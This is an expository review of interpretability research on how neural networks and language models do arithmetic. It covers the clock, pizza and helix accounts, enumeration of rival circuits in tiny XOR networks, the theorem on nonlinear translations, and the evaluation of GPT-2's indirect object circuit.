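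The first three midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Every answer has its own line, and the regions around these lines are the slices of the pizza. To read off the answer, the network has to double the angle, since 30 and 210 degrees both become 60 degrees when doubled. It can do this approximately with absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and two ReLU neurons make an absolute value. The resulting score for answer $c$ is

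$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)),$$

which is the clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. For 10 + 4 it is zero whatever $c$ is, so this circle gives no information about the answer. Other circles have to cover such cases. With 59 numbers no pair is exactly opposite, and a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not so on another.

Zhong and colleagues used this dependence on the difference to tell the algorithms apart. They grouped the input pairs by difference and measured how much the right answer's score varied within a group, relative to its variation overall. The ratio was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention. They also compared the effects of small changes to each number's embedding. Changing either embedding has the same effect if a network uses only their sum, but in the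 clock algorithm the effect of changing one depends on the other. The two effects were 99 percent similar with fixed attention and 33 percent similar with ordinary attention.

When Zhong and colleagues reduced the fixed-attention network to one circle, the pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in its scores and the clock formula 75 percent. A researcher who considered only the clock formula might have accepted 75 percent and attributed the rest to noise. But the clock formula would explain about 80 percent of the variance even in a perfect pizza network, because the two formulas differ only in the factor for distance from the centre.

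Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention set at various strengths between fixed and ordinary. One-layer networks switched from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm as attention grew stronger, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Some networks appeared to use one algorithm on some circles and the other on the rest. Only 34 percent of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy passed a strict test for circular embeddings, and only 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers did. In some of the networks that failed, the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not explain.

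### Whether the two algorithms are one

Universality is the idea that networks trained on similar tasks arrive at similar internal solutions. Two papers from 2025, by overlapping teams, argue that the pizza algorithm is not the counterexample to universality that it seemed to be.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compare the networks with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how a number can be identified from its remainders. To add 8 and 6 on a 12-hour clock, someone can divide the sum by 3 and by 4, which leaves a remainder of 2 each time. The only number from 0 to 11 with both remainders is 2. Each remainder picks out a coset, a set of equally spaced numbers, and the answer is the number that the two cosets share.

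A prime such as 59 can't be split up this way, so McCracken and colleagues allow approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on one of the network's circles. They found that first-layer neurons add a wave in $a$ to a wave in $b$:

$$\cos(wa + \phi) + \cos(wb + \psi).$$

Here $\phi$ and $\psi$ are phases, which determine where each wave peaks. Such a neuron is active when the answer falls in a particular approximate coset. The overlap of cosets from several circles identifies the answer, which no single coset can do alone.

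McCracken and colleagues also proved a bound on how many frequencies are enough if they are chosen at random. For a modulus of 113, it implies that six frequencies have at least a 90 percent chance of putting the right answer ahead of every other by more than 0.6, on a scale where the right answer scores 6. For a modulus of a million, 13 frequencies give at least as large a lead. The number needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the number that trained networks used grew in the same way. When the researchers replaced neurons with fitted waves, accuracy stayed at 100 percent across a wide range of training settings. The later layers of transformers needed an extra wave in $a + b$.

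At this level, clock and pizza are two ways of carrying out one scheme, much as one sorting method can be written in two programming languages. The scheme rules out some mechanisms, such as a table of memorised pairs, and even some networks for modular addition don't fit it. Networks with one hidden layer and no trained embeddings used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, far more than the logarithm of that count, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why. But the scheme leaves open everything that Zhong and colleagues measured. McCracken and colleagues extend it to permutation networks based on the coset account, which was itself incomplete.

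*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) makes a more specific claim about the shape that first-layer activity forms across all the inputs. If the two waves in each neuron have the same phase, the neurons can depend only on the sum of the two points, and their activity forms a flat disc, as in the pizza algorithm. If the phases are independent, the activity forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither case produces the single circle that the clock algorithm needs at this stage.

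They analysed a group of neurons in the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. The group's activity formed a disc, and two dimensions captured more than 99 percent of its variation. They then trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded which inputs activated each neuron most. With either kind of attention, these inputs were mostly pairs in which $a$ and $b$ were close on the relevant circle, as equal phases imply. The two kinds of attention differed by about 0.03 on a standard measure of the distance between distributions. Each differed by at least 0.17 from a design that receives the two embeddings side by side and whose activity formed a torus. For deeper networks, they counted the loops and enclosed hollows in the activity at each layer, and the two kinds of attention again gave nearly the same results.

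Their proof that the clock cannot occur assumes that neurons add a wave in $a$ to a wave in $b$, so it holds only to the extent that neurons fit that formula. In networks with ordinary attention the fit is imperfect, because a few neurons also contain a wave in $a + b$, which is what the clock algorithm computes. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also repeated the earlier tests on every combination of inputs and outputs. Neither test classified every network correctly, but the test based on the similarity of the effects of small changes still separated the two kinds of attention by 0.77 on the same distance measure, while the test based on the difference between inputs separated them by only 0.21.

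Whether the algorithms count as one therefore depends on the level of description:

| What is compared | Fixed and ordinary attention |
|---|---|
| Answers | Same |
| General scheme of overlapping approximate cosets | Same |
| Shape of first-layer activity | Nearly the same |
| Effects of small changes to each embedding | Usually different, with some overlap |
| Accuracy with only three circles left (one network of each kind) | 91 percent and 100 percent |

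Someone could treat clock and pizza as one algorithm when predicting how many circles a new network would use, but would have to account for the differences in the last two rows to predict which sums would go wrong after damage to the network.

### Multiplication and a harder addition task

The circular explanation has also been extended to modular multiplication, which for some time looked like a different kind of computation. Researchers had found waves of nearly every frequency in these networks and concluded that the algorithm was less interpretable. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to putting the numbers in the wrong order, and lists them instead as successive powers of one number. Modulo 7, for instance, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Counting from zero, 2 is in position 2 and 6 is in position 3. Adding these positions gives 5, and the number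 in position 5 is 5, which equals 2 × 6 modulo 7. With the numbers listed by successive powers, the network's embeddings contained only a few frequencies, and its neurons fell into groups by frequency.

The mechanism had looked complicated only because researchers were describing it in the wrong terms, and the accepted explanation of modular addition provided better ones.

*Assign and Add* (2026) reports another success in a small model that has to look up the values of variables before adding them. The inputs to the neurons in its second layer matched the sum of two waves almost perfectly. However, all these networks learned little besides modular arithmetic.

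### A helix in language models

Language models learn from text, where most addition is ordinary. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, three openly available models with roughly 6 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5 percent correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 percent and Llama3.1-8B 98.0 percent.

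They found that the models represent a number $a$ as a point on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with several circles. Nine quantities describe the point: $a$ itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. For 95, the circle of period 2 shows that the number is odd, the circle of period 10 shows that it ends in 5, and the line and the circle of period 100 give its approximate size.

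One test of whether the models use the helix ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and patched in activity for the right one. The real activity raised the score of the right answer by up to 8.34. Activity reconstructed from the helix raised it by up to 7.21, or 86 percent as much. A general-purpose summary with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the fit wasn't just a result of having nine adjustable quantities.

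Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the models add with the clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last position. MLP blocks 14 to 18 then construct a helix for $a + b$, and later blocks turn it into an answer. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced all but 1 percent of the neurons with their average activity, GPT-J still completed 80 percent of the prompts. When they also replaced the inputs to the remaining neurons with formulas based on the helix, the model kept about 75 percent of that performance.

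Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one. That step distinguishes the clock from other methods, since a pizza-like method or a stored table could start with the same two helices and produce the same final helix. They suspect that the models use the trigonometric formulas, but say that the clock might be one method among several. The helix for $a + b$ also had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

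The explanation is much less compact than the phrase "adds angles on a clock" suggests. Nine quantities describe a number, but the formula for each neuron has 27 fitted values, and GPT-J needed 4,587 neurons, for a total of about 124,000 fitted values. This is still far fewer than the activations they summarise.

### A bag of heuristics

A few months earlier, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about some of the same models. They examined Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In their account, a model does arithmetic with thousands of neurons that each follow a crude rule, rather than with a single procedure. The right answer gets the highest score because many of these rules each raise its score slightly. One neuron, for example, is active in subtractions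 whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range.

They first found a circuit for each model by patching. The Llama3-8B circuit kept 96 percent of the normalised score of the correct answer, on prompts that the model already got right. This figure is evidence of where the computation happens, but not of how it works. They then took the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers and compared each neuron's activity with a list of possible rules. For each operation, 91 percent of the 3,200 neurons matched at least one rule. That percentage is weaker evidence than it seems, because a long enough list of rules would match almost any neuron.

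Their ablations are more persuasive. When they switched off the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the prompts to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent, and it usually fell less on other prompts. They also used the rules to predict which neurons the model would need for a given prompt. Switching those off reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 of the predicted neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage of training they examined.

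The account explained the models' mistakes less well. Nikankin and colleagues expected prompts the models answered wrongly to have fewer applicable neurons than those they answered correctly, but on average they had more. The neurons' combined push towards the right answer was only slightly weaker on the wrongly answered prompts.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes something in between in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic built a substitute for the model's MLP blocks from 30 million features, which are units that are easier to interpret, and traced how the features influence one another. They found parallel pathways for addition, one of which estimates the approximate size of the sum while another determines its last digit. For 36 + 49, an estimate in the eighties and a last digit of 5 would together give 85.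 The last digit comes from features that behave like entries in a table. For example, one feature is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it favours answers ending in 5.

Lindsey and colleagues do not say how much of the model's addition these pathways explain overall. They say that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are a biased selection of the successes. The other two teams' percentages are not comparable with each other, because 96 percent measures how much a set of components preserves, while 75 percent measures how well formulas can replace the neurons' inputs.

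### Where the accounts really conflict

Some of the disagreement is about words. A neuron that is active when the sum is even follows both a crude rule and a wave of period 2. A neuron for sums ending in 5 fits a wave of period 10, and the table entries in Claude 3.5 Haiku likewise give a sum's position on a circle of period 10. Nikankin and colleagues accept that waves are part of the mechanism and object only to treating them as the whole mechanism.

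The accounts make different predictions about single neurons. A neuron that follows a wave of period 50 and is active for sums around 20 should also be active around 70, while a neuron with a rule for "sums between 10 and 30" should not. On the clock account, the neurons carry out one procedure at several periods, so a researcher who understands one group can predict how another will behave. If the model has a bag of unrelated rules, the researcher has to study each neuron separately.

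Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, come closest to a direct test. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. Language models arrange the months in a circle, so results from small networks suggest that the model should add on a circle of period 12, as the network of Nanda and colleagues added on circles that suited its modulus of 113.

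When asked what month is six months after August, the model added six and eight to get 14 and only then converted 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues showed this by moving activity between prompts. When they patched activity from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14. Across patches from month questions into sums, it gave the predicted number more than 60 percent of the time (counting answers that were too large by exactly 100) and never a month. Activity from questions with totals of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although both totals correspond to March. Patching in the other direction, from sums into questions about months, weekdays and hours, gave the predicted answer at least 40 percent of the time.

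These experiments also explain some of the model's mistakes. When asked which month is twenty months after October, the model gives the wrong answer, but patching can reveal that it had reached the correct total of 30. For the month questions it got wrong, the correct total appeared in 63 percent of the patches. The model often made its error when converting the total into a month.

The addition depended heavily on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 percent of the neurons in that MLP block. They formed separate groups, each of which computed the sum for one period, such as 2, 5 or 10. The model used the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. These findings are evidence against a collection of unrelated rules, at least for these small sums, and the grouping by period resembles the grouping by frequency in the small networks. The remainders for periods 2 and 5 together determine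 a total's last digit, which is an exact case of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. For example, an even total that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 must end in 4.

The result doesn't establish that the model uses the clock algorithm, because a group of neurons could compute the sum for its period in more than one way. The MLP blocks in Llama multiply pairs of internal signals, so they could in principle supply the products that the clock needs. The 28 neurons are also unlikely to account for all of the addition. When Feucht and colleagues adjusted the model's waves to change its answers, they had to make the waves ten times their normal size, which suggests that other parts of the model counteract the change.

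Nearly all this work concerns numbers that the model reads as a single unit of text. Some models read each digit separately, and Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that these must need additional steps to combine the digits. *Close enough?* (2026) reports Wen and colleagues' finding that answers to sums with about ten digits tend to be off by one. They attribute this to noise in an internal signal for the carry. Neither the clock nor the bag of heuristics, as originally described, includes such a signal.

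### How much the small networks were worth as evidence

Suppose that in 2022 a researcher gave a 10 percent probability to the hypothesis that language models add with a single trigonometric algorithm. The discovery of Nanda and colleagues should have raised this probability only modestly. Their network learned only modular addition, a task that suits circles, so it would quite probably have learned to use circles however language models add. If the discovery was twice as likely with the hypothesis true as with it false, the probability rises to 18 percent. The discovery of the pizza algorithm should then have lowered it, since changing the attention mechanism was enough to produce a different algorithm, or at least a different version of the same one.

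The results from small networks should have raised the researcher's confidence more in a weaker hypothesis, that language models represent numbers with waves of some kind. If the researcher initially gave this hypothesis a probability of 30 percent, and the results were three times as likely if it was true than if it was false, the new probability is 56 percent. These figures are invented, but the larger increase is justified because waves appeared in small networks of many designs, whereas the method of combining them varied or remained in dispute.

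The periods that language models use could have been predicted from how people write numbers. Because people write in base 10, it is useful for a model trained on their text to track last digits and whether a number is even. This did not apply to the small networks, whose frequencies suited the modulus they were trained on. Anyone who expected the same match to the modulus in questions about months would have predicted a period of 12 and been wrong about Llama-3.1-8B. The mistake would have been about which features of the small networks were general. A formal prior based on other networks can easily hide such a mistake if it treats "the same algorithm" as a yes-or-no question.

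The small networks were more useful as a source of hypotheses and tools. Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for circles because earlier researchers had found them, and Feucht and colleagues could design a decisive experiment because the small networks led to a definite prediction about months. Direct evidence about language models now outweighs anything the small networks can add, though it comes mostly from open models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. A researcher studying how a much larger model adds could reasonably expect waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, while leaving open how the model combines them.

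## Tiny networks in which every explanation can be listed

Researchers compared the explanations of addition in language models only with alternatives that somebody had thought of. In a network with a handful of neurons, a computer can check every possible explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* to find out whether only one explanation would pass the field's usual tests. In almost every network they trained, many explanations passed.

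The networks learn Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. The main example is XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A typical network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, which makes 6 + 9 + 3 = 18 connections. If a circuit is a choice of which connections to keep, there are at most $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ circuits, and a computer can run them all. With five neurons in each hidden layer, there are 40 connections and about a trillion possible circuits. Méloux and colleagues therefore limited their experiments on size to circuits that left out more than 30 percent of the network, so the counts from those experiments are lower bounds.

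### Two ways to search

One strategy is to find a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. Méloux and colleagues ran each candidate circuit with the rest of the network removed and kept it if it made no errors. Then, working layer by layer, they looked for a cutoff that divides each neuron's activity into 0s and 1s, and for a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that produces those values from the values of the neurons feeding into it.

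The other strategy is to choose an algorithm first and then look for it in the network. There are 56 formulas for XOR that use AND, OR and NOT and are at most three levels deep. One of them is "at least one input is 1, and not both are". For each formula, the researchers tried to assign every intermediate value, such as "at least one", to some of the neurons. They tested each assignment by patching. Suppose the network runs on the inputs 0 and 0, but with the "at least one" neurons set to their activity from a run on 0 and 1. According to the formula, the answer should change from 0 to 1. The share of such swaps in which the formula and the network agree is the interchange-intervention accuracy, and an assignment passed only if it scored 100 percent.

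In one XOR network, 85 circuits passed, with 45,543 interpretations in total, or about 536 per circuit. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on that network, and both passed, with 159 assignments between them. In a second XOR network, 59 circuits passed, with 114,230 interpretations, and four of the 56 formulas passed, with twelve assignments. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 under the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one assignment.

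The interpretations disagree less than these totals suggest. For one circuit in the second network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations, and many differ only in how a gate would respond to a pair of values that none of the four possible inputs produces. If interpretations count as the same when they give every neuron the same 0s and 1s on all four inputs, only six are left. Some of those six are different readings of one graded signal. The first neuron's activity is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one of them is 1, and lowest when both are. It can be truthfully described as a "not both" gate or a "neither" gate, depending on whether the cutoff for counting its activity as 1 is low or high.

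Other differences among the 24 interpretations are real. In some, the output depends only on the first neuron of the second hidden layer, and in others only on the second. Ablating each neuron would be a good way to decide between these interpretations, but the search for gates uses recorded activity and no ablations.

A network that learns only XOR also has a lot of spare capacity. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several functions at once, the number of explanations fell as they added functions, but only up to about four. A much larger network, which they trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, still had 3,209 circuits that passed in its last few layers alone. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) also reports rival circuits in pretrained language models.

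### Whether the smallest explanation wins

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes an example small enough to work by hand. An input $X$ is copied to two nodes, $A$ and $B$, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit that keeps only $A$ always gives the right output, and so does a circuit that keeps only $B$. As with the toy transformer's twin heads, a preference for small circuits cannot choose between these two. Forcing one node at a time to 1 while the input is 0 does separate the candidates:

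| | No intervention | $A$ forced to 1 | $B$ forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with $A$ only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with $B$ only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the largest circuit matches the network in every column, so someone who selected for small circuits first would have discarded the correct one.

The second XOR network, which was trained, shows much the same thing. Two of the four formulas that passed have only two intermediate values. One is "at least one, and not both", and the other is the same formula with both values negated. In each, the second neuron of the first hidden layer carries "not both" or its negation, while either the first or the third neuron can carry "at least one" or its negation. The two longer formulas, which have four assignments each, have four intermediate values because they compute XOR and then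 check again that at least one input is 1.

A preference for short formulas therefore cuts the twelve candidates to four, or to two if the two short formulas count as one, but it doesn't help choose between the first neuron and the third. Even if each extra intermediate value made a candidate a quarter as probable, each of the four short candidates would have a probability of only about 22 percent.

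A worse problem with the short candidates is that each leaves out a neuron that matters. Both the first and the third neuron pass the swap test, which means that swapping either one alone can change the network's answer. The longer formulas look longer than necessary, but they use both neurons.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that sparsity could not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also ask why anyone should dismiss an entirely different explanation for having one more node. With $A$ and $B$, the interventions that would distinguish the candidates were obvious. In a large network, a redundant pathway may operate only in some contexts, and finding an intervention that exposes it takes most of the effort.

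### When the translation does the work

So far each intermediate value had to correspond to particular neurons. Trained networks often spread a value across many neurons, so researchers commonly allow a translation between the network's activity and the algorithm's variables. They translate the activity, swap one variable and translate back. Most allow only linear translations, such as rotating the axes along which they measure the activity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens without that restriction.

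A made-up XOR network shows the difficulty. Its only hidden value is a number from 0 to 3 that records which pair of inputs the network received. The output layer gives 1 if that number is 1 or 2, and 0 otherwise.

| Inputs | Hidden number | "At least one" | "Not both" | "Equal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

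One algorithm combines "at least one" with "not both", and another negates "equal". With the table as the translation, both algorithms pass. To change "at least one" to 1 in a run on 0 and 0, a researcher finds a row in which "at least one" and "not both" are both 1 and writes its hidden number, 1 or 2, into the network. The output becomes 1, as the first algorithm predicts. If a swap requires a combination missing from the table, the researcher can assign it to any spare number that gives the required output. But the network never computes "at least one" or "equal" as a separate step, and those values come from the table instead.

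Sutter and colleagues prove that some translation of this kind exists for any algorithm that solves the task and any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an infinite one.
- Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
- From every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
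- The network solves the task.

The second condition lets the translation recover the whole input from any layer and calculate the algorithm's values from it. The third lets the translation turn altered values back into activity that gives the required answer.

Philosophers have made this kind of argument before. As *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) recounts, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system goes through the steps of every finite automaton, a simple model of a computer. John Searle argued that any sufficiently complex object implements any program under some description. Others replied that a real implementation must also respond correctly to interventions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes the new theorem as a stronger version of the old argument,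 because it holds even with that requirement.

The theorem guarantees that a translation exists but not that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained translations of increasing complexity, the most complex of which were neural networks. One task was to judge whether two pairs of objects were either both matched or both mismatched. With linear translations, an algorithm that compares each pair separately fitted the third layer much worse than the first, which seemed to show where the network held the comparisons. With complex translations, the algorithm fitted every layer almost perfectly, and this apparent finding disappeared. It even scored above 80 percent on networks with random weights. But another algorithm, which copies the first object and does the rest in a single step, stayed near 50 percent, apparently because the translations were not complex enough.

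Results for language models were more extreme. The task was to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. With a complex translation, an algorithm for this task matched untrained models of every tested size with 100 percent accuracy. Untrained models cannot do the task, so the answers must have come from the translation.

### What justifies a simple translation

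Suppose a linear translation would succeed with probability 0.8 if the network used the algorithm, and with probability 0.05 if it didn't. A success then multiplies the odds that the network uses the algorithm by 16. If any translation is allowed, success is nearly certain either way, so it leaves the odds almost unchanged. A successful match is therefore evidence only because the translation is restricted. Simplicity acts through the likelihood here, as it did when a rigid account of four attention heads predicted one pattern of damage. But the figures of 0.8 and 0.05 are assumptions about how networks store information, and a general preference for simplicity doesn't support them.

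The best argument for linear translations is that a component usually begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, so it can immediately use whatever a linear translation can read. Geiger and colleagues call this a decent heuristic. However, some small recurrent networks store sequences in a way that no linear translation can separate. A linear search would miss a variable stored this way, so a failed match is not strong evidence that the variable is absent.

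A successful linear match can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear translations can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one experiment, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

Sutter and colleagues noticed that in a language model with 410 million parameters, the accuracy of linear translations rose during training roughly in step with the model's own ability. They find this suggestive but say they cannot formally justify the intuition. Linear translations sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even the linear ones may have been doing part of the task. Researchers had a similar debate about probes, small classifiers trained to read a variable from a network's activity. A complex probe can learn the task by itself, and researchers never agreed on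 how complex a probe should be.

Two checks depend less on a fixed limit. The first repeats the search on networks with random weights. If a match on the trained network beats the matches on 20 random ones, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a p-value of 1/21, or just under 0.05. The complex translations for language models would fail this check, because the untrained models already scored 100 percent. The second check tests the translation on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested a complex translation on sentences with names that were not in its training data, its accuracy was low.

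Geiger and colleagues argue that the main reason to restrict translations is to predict behaviour on new cases. Suppose a child can judge whether two shapes match, judge whether two faces match, and then compare the two answers. If the child uses a general notion of sameness, the same method should work for arrows. A translation that only records the right answers for shapes and faces gives no reason to expect the method to work for arrows. On this view, linear translations should be preferred only to the extent that they predict behaviour on new inputs better than other translations do.

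### Whether there has to be only one

Some researchers would accept several explanations as long as each one predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously, noting that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different basic quantities but make identical predictions. They also mention a dispute over patching, in which critics showed that a patch can have its intended effect by activating a normally dormant pathway. Defenders replied, among other things, that the resulting explanation still allowed prediction and control.

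Given the theorem, control seems too weak a requirement. Geiger and colleagues note that a match under any translation, however contrived, in principle gives perfect control over the network in the algorithm's terms. They accept that the network then implements the algorithm, but not that the algorithm explains much. Prediction is a stronger requirement if it includes inputs that nobody used to find the match.

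The reply also doesn't establish truth. If two incompatible explanations predict and control equally well, their usefulness is a reason to use either one but not to believe it. Choosing the shorter one is then a matter of convenience, so simplicity is what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanatory value, not a virtue. Physicists can accept this because they can convert one formulation of mechanics into the other, but "the first neuron carries the value" can't be converted into "the third neuron carries it" in that way.

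A researcher can still believe whatever the surviving explanations have in common. In all twelve assignments for the second XOR network, the second neuron distinguishes two 1s from every other input, so this claim is fairly safe. For this reason, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the surviving explanations, and adds that anyone who wants to claim the one true algorithm first needs evidence that singles it out.

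## The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 and its rivals

Even a small, old language model has too many possible explanations for any computer to list. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads, and these can form about $2 \times 10^{43}$ different sets. Researchers therefore have to find a circuit by intervening on the model, and then test whether they have missed anything. The best-known attempt, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. The model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3 percent of 100,000 such sentences. The task has become a standard test case, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses it.

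### Finding the missing name

Three steps are enough to solve the task: list the names, drop any name that appears twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads, in seven classes, that carry out roughly these steps.

| Class | Heads | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", find the first one |
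| Induction | 4 | Also detect the repetition, using what the previous token heads copied |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the end of the sentence, steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Mostly take over if the name movers fail |

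They traced the circuit backwards from the output with path patching, which changes what one head sends directly to a chosen later component without changing what it sends elsewhere. They then tested whether each class of heads did the job they had assigned to it. For the name movers, they calculated what each head would output if it attended only to one name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

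The S-inhibition heads could work by passing on which name to avoid or which position to avoid. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' output from sentences in which one or both signals were wrong. The right name's lead over the wrong one was then close to

$$2.31\,p + 0.99\,n,$$

where $p$ is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed. The name signal $n$ works the same way, except that it is 0 if the signal concerns an unrelated name. Position therefore mattered more than twice as much as the name itself, which nobody could have guessed from the three-step summary.

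How small the circuit is depends on what one counts. It contains 18 percent of the model's attention heads, but Wang and colleagues give its size as 1.1 percent because they count each head separately at every position in the sentence. Neither figure includes the MLP blocks, which they left in place throughout. The circuit depends on these blocks, since the model preferred the wrong name when Wang and colleagues removed every MLP block after the first.

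### Faithful, complete and minimal

Let $F(C)$ be the right name's average lead when a researcher keeps only the heads in circuit $C$ and replaces every other head's output with an average. Wang and colleagues took that average over sentences with three unrelated names, to keep the grammar but remove the information about which name repeats. The whole model's lead, $F(M)$, was 3.56, and the circuit's lead differed from it by 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87 percent of the behaviour.

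A figure like this cannot reveal a missing duplicate. In the toy transformer with twin heads, a circuit that includes only one twin is perfectly faithful. Wang and colleagues therefore also required completeness, which means that the circuit and the model should still match after a researcher removes the same heads from both. For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit,

$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

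should be small. If $C$ contains one twin and $K$ is that twin, the circuit fails while the model carries on with the other, so the difference is large.

Minimality requires every head $v$ in the circuit to matter in some situation. For each $v$ there should be a set $K$ of other heads in the circuit for which

$$\big|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)\big|$$

is large. The set $K$ is necessary because removing one twin does nothing while the other is present.

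GPT-2 small has redundant heads for this task. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the correct name's lead over the subject fell by only 5 percent because other heads took over. They added eight of these to the circuit as backup name movers, using a cutoff they call arbitrary. Four behaved much like name movers, but one tended to copy the subject. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but they did not test this.

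Backup heads make both criteria harder to interpret. Some do very little in the undamaged model, but a complete circuit has to include them because removing the name movers would otherwise harm the circuit much more than the model. They meet the minimality criterion because $K$ can include the name movers. Even with a well-chosen $K$, two backup heads each changed the lead by only 0.04, about 1 percent of the model's total, whereas one induction head changed it by 1.15, or 32 percent. The finished circuit therefore describes both how the model normally works and how it compensates for damage.

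Wang and colleagues also built a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers. Its lead differed from the model's by only 0.1, a closer match than the 26-head circuit achieved, so it was better on both size and faithfulness. It did worse on completeness when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes from both circuit and model. They then searched, one head at a time, for the sets whose removal made circuit and model differ most. The difference reached 3.09 for the 26-head circuit, which is 87 percent of the model's original lead, and was similarly large for the simpler one. Neither circuit is complete, and the sets found by this search give little indication of what is missing because they mix heads from several classes.

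### Statistical tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned requirements like these into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits. Two of the six came from transformers whose weights a compiler had written to carry out a known program, so the right circuit was known in advance. Both of those met all three strict standards. The indirect object circuit met none of them:

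- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the model should each do better than the other on about half the prompts. The circuit did better on 24 percent.
- **Independence.** With the circuit removed, the rest of the model's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the whole model's score. The two were related ($p = 0.01$).
- **Minimality.** Removing any of the circuit's connections should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. For comparison, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and removed connections from those. Some of the circuit's own connections mattered no more.

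These failures are weaker evidence against the circuit than they seem. A circuit that fell 1 percent short of the model on every prompt would get the worst possible result on the equivalence test. The minimality test removes one connection at a time and leaves the rest of the circuit intact, so a backup head's connections could easily fail it even though the head satisfies Wang and colleagues' criterion.

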